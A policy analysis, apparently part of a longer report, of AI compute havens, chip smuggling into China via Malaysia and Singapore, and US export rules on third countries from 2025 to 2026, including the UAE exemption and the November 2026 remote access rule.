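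Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so developers couldn't avoid it by moving away. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, so neither claim was tested.

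The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving California in 2025 over the state's scrutiny of the company's corporate restructuring. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave.

Companies have more often kept products out of Europe:

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months after the United States, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.
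- Apple delayed several AI features for European iPhones in 2024 and blamed EU competition law.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it wouldn't release its models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. The underlying quarrel was about using Europeans' posts as training data.

None of these companies cited a duty to test for dangerous capabilities as its reason, and none needed to train anywhere new. A rule that applies when a company sells a model in a market gives it a reason to withhold the model from that market, but not to train it elsewhere. Meta took an even easier option in July 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and kept doing business in Europe.

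American developers have given other reasons for building abroad. When OpenAI announced a data-centre project in northern Norway in 2025, it cited hydropower and a cool climate. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and adopts much of the EU's market law, so it would be a poor choice for avoiding EU rules. OpenAI's project in the United Arab Emirates is closer to what one would expect of a haven, but its backers cite electricity, investment and the spread of American technology. Companies drawn by weak safety rules probably wouldn't say so publicly.

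Developers gain almost nothing under California's law by moving their training hardware out of state. OpenAI already trains in Texas and xAI in Tennessee, and the law still covers both.

The lack of cases proves little if nobody would have noticed one. Developers seldom disclose where they train a particular model, and a company could give electricity prices as the reason for a move. But reporters found out about a training run on 300 servers in Malaysia that the company had worked to disguise. A move involving 100,000 chips would be much harder to hide, although the motive might not become public.

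### From denied chips to safety duties

DeepSeek reportedly had enough chips in China in 2025 and trained there, while Alibaba and ByteDance increased their overseas training after losing access to the H20. That is what one would expect if companies went abroad because they couldn't get chips otherwise. DeepSeek is only one company, and DePue's analysis casts some doubt on this explanation, but nothing in the record suggests that any of these companies went to Malaysia to escape China's own AI rules.

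A developer avoiding a safety test would already have its chips, and moving abroad would take time. The unnamed company spent more than eight weeks preparing for Malaysia. In the earlier example of a 60-day testing delay, each day cost the developer $20 million, so eight weeks would cost $1.12 billion. Moving would cost another $0.3 billion, for a total of $1.42 billion. Escaping the rule was worth $1.25 billion, so the developer would do better to take the test.

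That calculation understates the advantage of training in a haven. Some of the eight weeks went on work that any training run needs, and a company with a permanent cluster overseas wouldn't lose the remaining time on every run. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity on contracts of five to seven years. An American developer with a similar lease in the Gulf could switch a run there quickly, and if a rule would delay its model by a year, even a slow move would be worthwhile.

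The Chinese companies' own government also supported them, or at least did not oppose them. The rules they avoided were American, and the United States could restrict the chips but had little power over the companies, their staff or their offices in Beijing and Hangzhou. A developer escaping a safety duty, by contrast, would usually be defying its home government. It would have far more to lose, and the host state would be helping it against a government that can also cut off the chips.

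The practical side of the Chinese experience applies more readily to developers elsewhere. Chinese companies moved training abroad within months, changed the name on the contract when questioned, and found hosts that made few inquiries. After the November rule, a consultant at Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan instead. If host states have no duties, an American or European developer could use the same middlemen.

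Where Chinese companies rent chips suggests that they care about oversight as well as chips. Before November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Virginia, yet most of the known rentals were in Southeast Asia. Tan thinks the most likely explanation is that the US government can collect intelligence far more easily inside its own borders. If so, these developers chose a jurisdiction because its authorities see less, though little is known about Chinese rentals in the United States.

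## Chips diverted through third countries

Diverted chips end up in China, whereas chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia stay there. A data centre brings its host country years of investment and rent, but a transit country earns little from diversion beyond freight charges, and its government may never learn that the chips passed through.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's total. These figures exclude capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

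Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from chips that went missing outside China and from chips on sale inside it, and then combined the results.

To estimate the number of missing chips, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported in 2024 and 2025, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that, one involving staff of the American server maker Super Micro and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

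The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Suppose three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range for each. Taking off another fifth for faulty reporting leaves about 150,000 chips. The true total is then about 600,000 if a quarter of all diversion comes to light, 1.5 million if a tenth does, and 190,000 if four-fifths does. Epoch AI's full calculation gives 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

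Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI's central value of about 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, on the reasoning that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. In the simplified version, a maximum of 60% would raise the low end of the resulting estimate to about 250,000.

Epoch AI estimated the number of restricted chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. It assumed roughly 40 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and arrived at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Journalists can find these sellers because selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China and the sellers want customers.

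The two results are fairly close, but they aren't independent. Some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may have come from the Super Micro case. Averaging the two results therefore probably makes the final range too narrow.

Epoch AI also took much of its resale method from an earlier study, CNAS (2025), so their similar results only weakly confirm each other. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

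The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips into China between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking sales of the H20. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall when the ban ended. Offshore training also grew after the H20 was banned, so smuggling and offshore training both seem to respond to what buyers can get legally.

### China's import records and Malaysia's export records

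Customs offices in two countries should record roughly the same trade between them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The reasoning is that exporters have more reason than Chinese importers to misdeclare AI servers, because an honest export declaration may alert American investigators or the supplier. Chinese importers have less reason to lie, although Chinese authorities do discourage purchases of American chips. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers that the shippers had declared as "computer components", according to *Customs Department Seizes RM52.9 Million In AI Chips At KLIA*. Malaysian statistics would record exports like these under the wrong heading,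 if at all.

At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. These may be the same chips that appear in the court cases, so adding them to that estimate could count them twice.

The mismatch could also have innocent causes:

- *Routes through other countries.* China normally attributes an import to the country that made the goods, while an exporting country may record only the next stop. If a factory in Johor sells a server through a distributor in Singapore, China may count an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Singapore. Johor has real server factories. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new capacity there could turn out up to 5,000 racks a month, and many servers contain no restricted chip.
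- *Broad categories.* The main customs heading for computers covers cheap notebooks as well as AI servers, as Tom's Hardware notes of Taiwanese data. Two customs offices can classify the same machine differently.
- *Goods in transit.* Servers that only pass through a free-trade zone, where goods can change planes without formally entering the country, may never count as Malaysian exports.
- *Prices.* The importer's figure may include freight and a reseller's markup. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, but even doubling Malaysia's figure leaves a gap of $2.6 billion.

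Prices alone can't explain the mismatch, but indirect routes might explain much of it. Comparing Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong with what those places sent on to China would help separate lawful trade from smuggling.

### Criminal cases

Court records give more detail than trade statistics, but most of the large sums in them are still allegations.

| Case | Status in early December 2026 | Value |
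|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, United States | Guilty plea, October 2025 | At least $160m, including attempted exports |
| Super Micro staff, United States | Indictment, March 2026 | $2.5bn |
| Three people, United States | Arrests, March 2026 | About $170m |
| Earthmade Computer's owner, United States | Charges, October 2026 | More than $300m |
| Aperia Group and Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | Charges, 2025 and 2026 | About $390m |

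The Hao Global case is the best established. The Houston company and its founder admitted exporting or trying to export H100 and H200 chips, and investigators traced more than $50 million in payments to China, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China. At $25,000 each, the price implied by Epoch's figures for Aperia, those chips would be worth about $44 million, little more than a quarter of the case's headline value.

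The Super Micro case has the largest effect on the totals. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the company and two associates of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers through a front company in 2024 and 2025. They have not charged Super Micro itself. By Epoch AI's account of the indictment, prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone, while FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, gives $150 million for the same two months. Prosecutors say that most of the front company's orders went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers went there.

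Malaysia and Singapore appear as transit points in several of these cases. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors allege that one shipment of 27 servers worth about $7.6 million went through Kuala Lumpur to a buyer in China, as Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports. They also allege false statements about the end user, as American prosecutors do in the March arrests.

Singapore doesn't enforce export controls that the United States imposes alone, but it has used its own fraud law against diversion, since lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods. Police charged three men in February 2025 over false claims about who would use servers bought from suppliers including Dell and Super Micro. *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that police charged Aperia's chief financial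 officer in April 2026 and that the servers may have gone on to Malaysia.

In July 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges, including money laundering, and the first charges against companies in the investigation. Aperia denies the allegations, and its former chief executive has pleaded not guilty to all 11 charges, according to Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*.

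Fraud law applies only if someone deceived the supplier. If a supplier's own managers knew where the servers were going, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, a Singaporean court might find it harder to identify a victim.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg. It imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Much of the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips on a large scale rests on this gap of about 50,000. Those chips might instead have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia hadn't counted, so in Epoch AI's model the number that reached China ranges from none to all of them.

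The Information has claimed that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this. If the claim is true, this one network diverted more chips than all the cases in Epoch AI's list combined, which total about 157,000.

Internal documents that Reuters reviewed suggest Megaspeed had a large chip-rental business. They record $13.3 billion of contracts, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Some of the largest were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, for computing capacity in overseas data centres. The documents don't identify the end users or show any hardware reaching China. Renting chips to Chinese companies was mostly legal at the time, so these contracts are poor evidence of diversion.

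The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected it with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. When the two departments described the case publicly in November 2026, the Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

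On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, the United States trade blacklist. The six were its parent company Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries, a Thai subsidiary and Apex, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Companies now need a licence to send American goods to any of the seven, and the department will normally refuse one. It cited a risk of chips reaching unauthorised users, which is a lower standard than proof that they had.

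Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted any chips and that its listing was a mistake.

The US blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and only after press reports about close ties between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Senator Pete Ricketts said the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The department had listed no new companies since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that Washington was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Evidently, a supplier state can also tolerate suspected diversion for diplomatic reasons.

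According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), a week after the listing the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used serial numbers to confirm that it had sold a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data centre, to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. This is unusually direct evidence that chips sold in a third country reached China. Financing documents link the Shanghai site to Alice Huang but don't show that Megaspeed handled the rack. Gigabyte says it had the required permits and a signed promise from the customer not to resell to restricted destinations.

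### Why Singapore pays for chips it doesn't use

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips are in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The gap is mostly due to billing. A multinational may buy through its Singapore office and have the servers sent straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in another country, and Nvidia records the sale under Singapore because it sent the invoice there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says the vast majority of these chips never enter Singapore.

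The difference between 22% and 1% therefore does not measure smuggling, but it shows why diversion through a Singapore company is hard to stop. Singapore can question the company that placed the order, but its customs officers never see the goods. The country that receives the goods can inspect them but may know nothing about the buyer. Wong says his government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their chips, but those data centres account for only the 1%.

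### Do transit states tolerate diversion?

A government might ignore diversion because it profits from the trade or doesn't want to take sides between the United States and China. Another might be willing to act but lack the laws, staff or information to do so. These cases can look alike from outside because the chips get through either way.

Some evidence suggests that governments in Southeast Asia tolerate diversion. Malaysia's trade minister rejected reports of smuggling in early 2025 and promised tighter rules only under American pressure. Singapore refuses to enforce American controls as a matter of policy. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* notes that the region's governments have tried to stay neutral and attract data centres from both the United States and China. Malaysia has also chosen not to require data centres to disclose their end users, which is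 partly why it does not know who they are.

But both governments have acted when they had grounds to. Singapore opened an investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, four months before the joint inspection. Singapore's prosecutors found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the server declarations, and cited the limited information they had received from the United States and other countries. Police warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore.

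Malaysian customs made a second seizure in October 2026, taking 30 servers worth about $12 million, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials suspect the same syndicate of five smuggling attempts. The trade minister has asked Nvidia for its know-your-customer records and the names of its Malaysian buyers, which suggests that the government does not want the trade to continue.

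Singapore and Malaysia have export-control systems, Thailand has only partly put its system into effect, and Indonesia has none, according to CNA. The Rakyat Post says Malaysia's government admits that it has no specific law against re-exporting chips. This seems to conflict with the July 2025 permit rule, which customs officers used to justify their seizures.

Lack of information seems the better explanation for Singapore, and for Malaysia since mid-2025. Before that, Malaysia's government was probably closer to indifferent, since it earned little from chips in transit and bore little of the harm that the United States feared. Its behaviour changed once inaction put its own data centres' chip supply at risk. Governments might do less to enforce an AI safety rule that carried no such penalty, even with the same laws and customs officers.

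### What enforcement records miss

Malaysia's two reported seizures in 2026 came to 102 servers, or about 800 chips if each server held eight. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched trade data for restricted chips by name and found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is less than 1% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records. The group thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

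The records also lag behind events. American officials stopped shipments to the front company in the Super Micro case long before prosecutors announced charges, and other investigations may still be secret. A rise in cases might reflect more investigators rather than more smuggling. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, and penalties 18 times as high as under Biden, but neither figure measures how many chips were successfully smuggled.

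Most cases trace the chips only as far as the middleman, so they provide little information about who used them or what for. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, far too few to train a frontier model. But large buyers could combine many orders, and others may import chips themselves, without a dealer whom journalists could find. Even an accurate count of smuggled chips wouldn't show how many are in clusters large enough for frontier training.

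Records also over-represent the places where investigators look. Malaysia appears often partly because its customs officers make and announce seizures, and partly because the United States asked it in March 2025 to monitor every Nvidia shipment. A country that never inspects its free-trade zones will report no seizures, however many chips pass through them.

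## United States rules for third countries, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued three sets of rules on supplying advanced chips to third countries. Countries that can't make these chips must import them, so a supplier state can attach conditions to the sale even if the importing government signs no agreement. These rules are therefore the closest thing to a test of whether a supplier state can close a haven without the host's consent. They deal with chip denials, and none requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

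### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, but relaxed that requirement for some countries. The United States' 18 closest partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Most other countries, including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, faced a cap on how many they could buy.

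The caps limited total processing performance (TPP), the American government's measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,824. A capped country could import 790 million TPP in total by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

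A country or company could go beyond the cap in several ways:

- A customer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.
- A cloud company from the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply for an approved status. It could then put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one capped country, as long as it kept at least 75% in the United States and the partner countries.
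- A company from a capped country could apply to import up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years if it met strict security standards.
- A government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

Only the last of these needed anything from the host government. The caps themselves would have applied whether or not it agreed.

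The AI Diffusion Rule's caps on chip exports would have slowed the growth of a haven but not kept frontier training out of it. At 40% of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights). That would have made it harder for a Chinese company to train such a model on rented chips in Malaysia and take its weights back to China.

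BIS, the bureau that runs the export controls, never enforced the rule. Most of the rule's requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would drop them. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule let ten European Union members buy freely but capped the other 17, along with Israel and Switzerland.

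BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The rule had no replacement for the 18 months before that, while Alibaba and ByteDance expanded their training in Southeast Asia. BIS retained one important part of the old framework, which keeps advanced chips under American control after a foreign manufacturer builds them into a server in any country.

The approvals that followed allowed much more computing power than the caps. In November 2025 the United States let G42 buy 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to what Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) quotes as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". At about 54,000 TPP each, the chips total 1.9 billion TPP. That is more than twice what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the whole UAE by the end of 2027, although G42 could have applied for the higher company limit.

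Nobody had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, so it provides no evidence about whether caps work, but it does show how hard they are to introduce. A rule meant to close every haven at once has to restrict friendly countries too, and those countries and the companies that sell to them can press for its repeal before it takes effect.

### The exemption for the United Arab Emirates

In July 2026 the Trump administration tried a bargain with a single host country, the UAE. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which licences their buyers need. It removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and put it in A:5, a group generally reserved for close allies. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Abu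 Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years.

The new status is narrower than it sounds, because most Emirati companies still need a licence for advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the buyers that don't:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
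- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for 270 days.

The period for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027. To keep their access, they must by then have become American companies or applied for a new approval. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets becoming an American company as moving headquarters to the United States. Other Emirati companies can ask BIS to add them to the list, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process undefined.

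The condition on G42 is an unusual way to deal with a haven. A host state can normally regulate a data centre because it is on the state's territory, and often because its operator is based there too. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, its data centres would stay in Abu Dhabi but the company would come under American law. Washington could then require G42 to keep records, check customers or report large training runs without asking the Emirati government. The practical effect would depend on who controlled G42 after the move, since a company with an American head office and the same Emirati owners might still follow Abu Dhabi's wishes when the two governments disagreed.

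Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that it is unclear what the United States received in return for the change. BIS justified it by citing the two countries' military partnership, the UAE's support in the war with Iran and its commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. The UAE had also promised to match its own AI spending with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

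Most of these gains have little to do with havens. Investment in American data centres helps American industry, and military cooperation helps the armed forces, but neither makes it harder to misuse a cluster in Abu Dhabi. The commitment on diversion is relevant to misuse, and there are signs that it is more than a promise. In Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department says that G42 already had a "Regulated Technology Environment" in operation and was exploring further monitoring with its American partners. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict these arrangements are.

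The critics also have a point about timing. A supplier state has the most leverage before it grants access, and the UAE now has the status it wanted. The expiry date preserves some of that leverage over G42 and Core42, but the American companies on the list have no such deadline.

An Emirati data centre is therefore a poor place for a Chinese company to escape American chip controls, but nothing in the arrangement would stop an American developer from training there to avoid a safety test. Seven of the eight exempt American companies build their own AI models, and several of those seven are leading frontier developers. The exception is probably Oracle, which mainly rents out computing power.

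### The remote access rule

The third rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed most of the gap that Chinese companies had used. BIS issued it days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

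The rule restricts the supply of chips and does not regulate the rental contract itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The restricted countries are Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered.

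Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives about 758 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would take about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶, California's threshold for frontier models. The table uses the same arithmetic for rentals from before the rule. Its times for B200s are slightly longer than the earlier ones because it counts a B200 as about 2.3 H100s, based on each chip's TPP, instead of 2.5.

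| Rental | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rental below the threshold | 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | About 10½ years |
| Unnamed Chinese developer, Malaysia | About 2,400, if H100s | 38 million | 3 | More than 3 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300, if B200s | 83 million | 7 | About 18 months |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | About 12 weeks |

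The threshold is therefore well below what frontier training needs. It is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let any one customer buy each year without a licence. A low threshold makes some sense, because 758 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in about a year and could adapt an existing frontier model much sooner. A low threshold also limits how many copies of a finished model a Chinese company can run abroad. Because the threshold is measured in TPP, fewer chips are needed to exceed it as chips get faster. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed it.

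A company can't avoid the rule by spreading a rental over several sites if the sites are *linked data centres*, which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A digital connection is enough to link them. Ten unconnected operators could still each rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company. That would be a serious loophole for running finished models, which can work on small groups of chips, but a minor one for training a large model, because the chips used for training have to exchange data constantly.

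The threshold is less clear for an operator with many small customers. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. Each company uses about 1.6 million TPP, but together they use 15.8 million. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule is unclear on whether the operator must add up its customers' use.

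### Checking the customer's customers

Chip sellers have to find out who will use their chips. For example, a server company that sells to a data centre in Thailand has to get information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping.

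These checks also have to cover indirect use. A Japanese company might rent chips in Thailand, train a model on them and supply the model to a company in Shanghai. The licence requirement can apply to this, even though the data centre's customer is Japanese.

In 2025, a Chinese developer trained a model in Malaysia through a local shell company and benefited from silence about who owned the company. Under the new rule, a data centre that doesn't know who is behind such a customer risks losing its chip supply. The checks can still fail if the customer's owners lie or hide behind another layer of companies.

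The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after installing the chips, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips never move. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that filing an application by then isn't enough.

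The penalty for missing the deadline is possible "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, because it needs new chips every few years, but less of a threat to one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS has given these operators another reason to hesitate. It claims that its 2023 controls already covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises anyone who broke that rule to report themselves, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An operator that applies for a licence may therefore have to describe rentals that BIS considers illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable, and a court might reject them, but few companies that depend on American chips would want to bring the challenge. The 49% limit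 on Chinese business in Nvidia's contracts is just under BIS's threshold.

BIS will review applications under the remote access control case by case. For direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, it presumes it will refuse most applications, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). This leaves the government free to approve some rentals, perhaps as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

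### Pressure on host governments

The second main part of the rule applies to five countries where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments of advanced chips to or within these countries now need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

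BIS's reviews of these licences put pressure on the host government. National Law Review (2026) reports that the bureau will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with American enforcement. A Malaysian cloud company that obeys every rule could therefore lose a licence because its government doesn't inspect enough shipments. The company would then have a reason to lobby for better inspections.

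The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens host states directly. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that the Commerce Department will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider consequences for them, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals that take part in evasion could be added to the Entity List.

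In the earlier model of the host state's choice, these threats are the penalty *F*, which could be very large for some hosts. Latiff and Kok reported for Reuters that Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. If a dispute with Washington would lose Malaysia a tenth of that, a 1% chance of the dispute would mean an expected loss of $95 million. That is more than the $80 million penalty that deterred the small state in the earlier example, although investment in a country is worth less to its government than the same amount in revenue.

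Washington would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. An exemption in the rule makes this easier. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence for the five countries as long as their suppliers file monthly reports, so the government could cut off a country's local operators while Microsoft and Google continued to build there. Import restrictions would be more expensive, since Malaysia assembles servers for American customers. American officials have also been reluctant to act while trying to improve relations with Beijing, as the long delay in blacklisting Megaspeed suggests.

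The exemption is the rule's largest limitation as a model for a safety agreement, because an American developer can still place 100,000 chips in Johor and train whatever it likes. The monthly reports must list the buyer, its ultimate parent, the final destination, any other end users, and the type, quantity and TPP of the chips. Over time they would give the American government a fairly complete record of new shipments to American companies in the five countries. The reports don't show what anyone trains on the chips, but a regulator could use them to decide which data centres to ask about training.

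The remote access control has no such exemption and applies in every country. An American cloud company in Malaysia needs permission to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer, and so does G42 in Abu Dhabi, even though G42 can buy the chips without a licence. The UAE, which negotiated with Washington, got better terms for its own buyers than Malaysia, which had the rules imposed on it. BIS presumes that it will approve licences for Emirati buyers but reviews those for Malaysian buyers case by case.

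### How governments and markets reacted

Investors expected the rule to hurt Southeast Asian data centres. On 17 November, the day after BIS released the text, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure, each fell nearly 20%. YTL Power, which works with Nvidia on AI projects, fell almost 10%. Alibaba fell 5% and Tencent 3%. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose 7%, presumably because investors thought Chinese companies would have to buy more chips at home.

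The Singapore government said within hours that it was studying the rule and talking to the companies affected. It also said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. This softened its long-standing refusal to enforce controls that the United States imposes alone, but it did not promise to enforce the new ones. Malaysia went further and told operators not to serve companies that the United States had blacklisted. China condemned the rule and promised to protect its interests.

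Analysts disagreed mainly about the long term. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Reuters that losing remote access would be a severe bottleneck for Chinese technology companies in the short term but would push them to develop their own chips. If he is right, the rule will gradually weaken the leverage it depends on. A Chinese supplier of good AI chips could sell them to any host that Washington had cut off, so the threat of stopping American deliveries would deter hosts much less.

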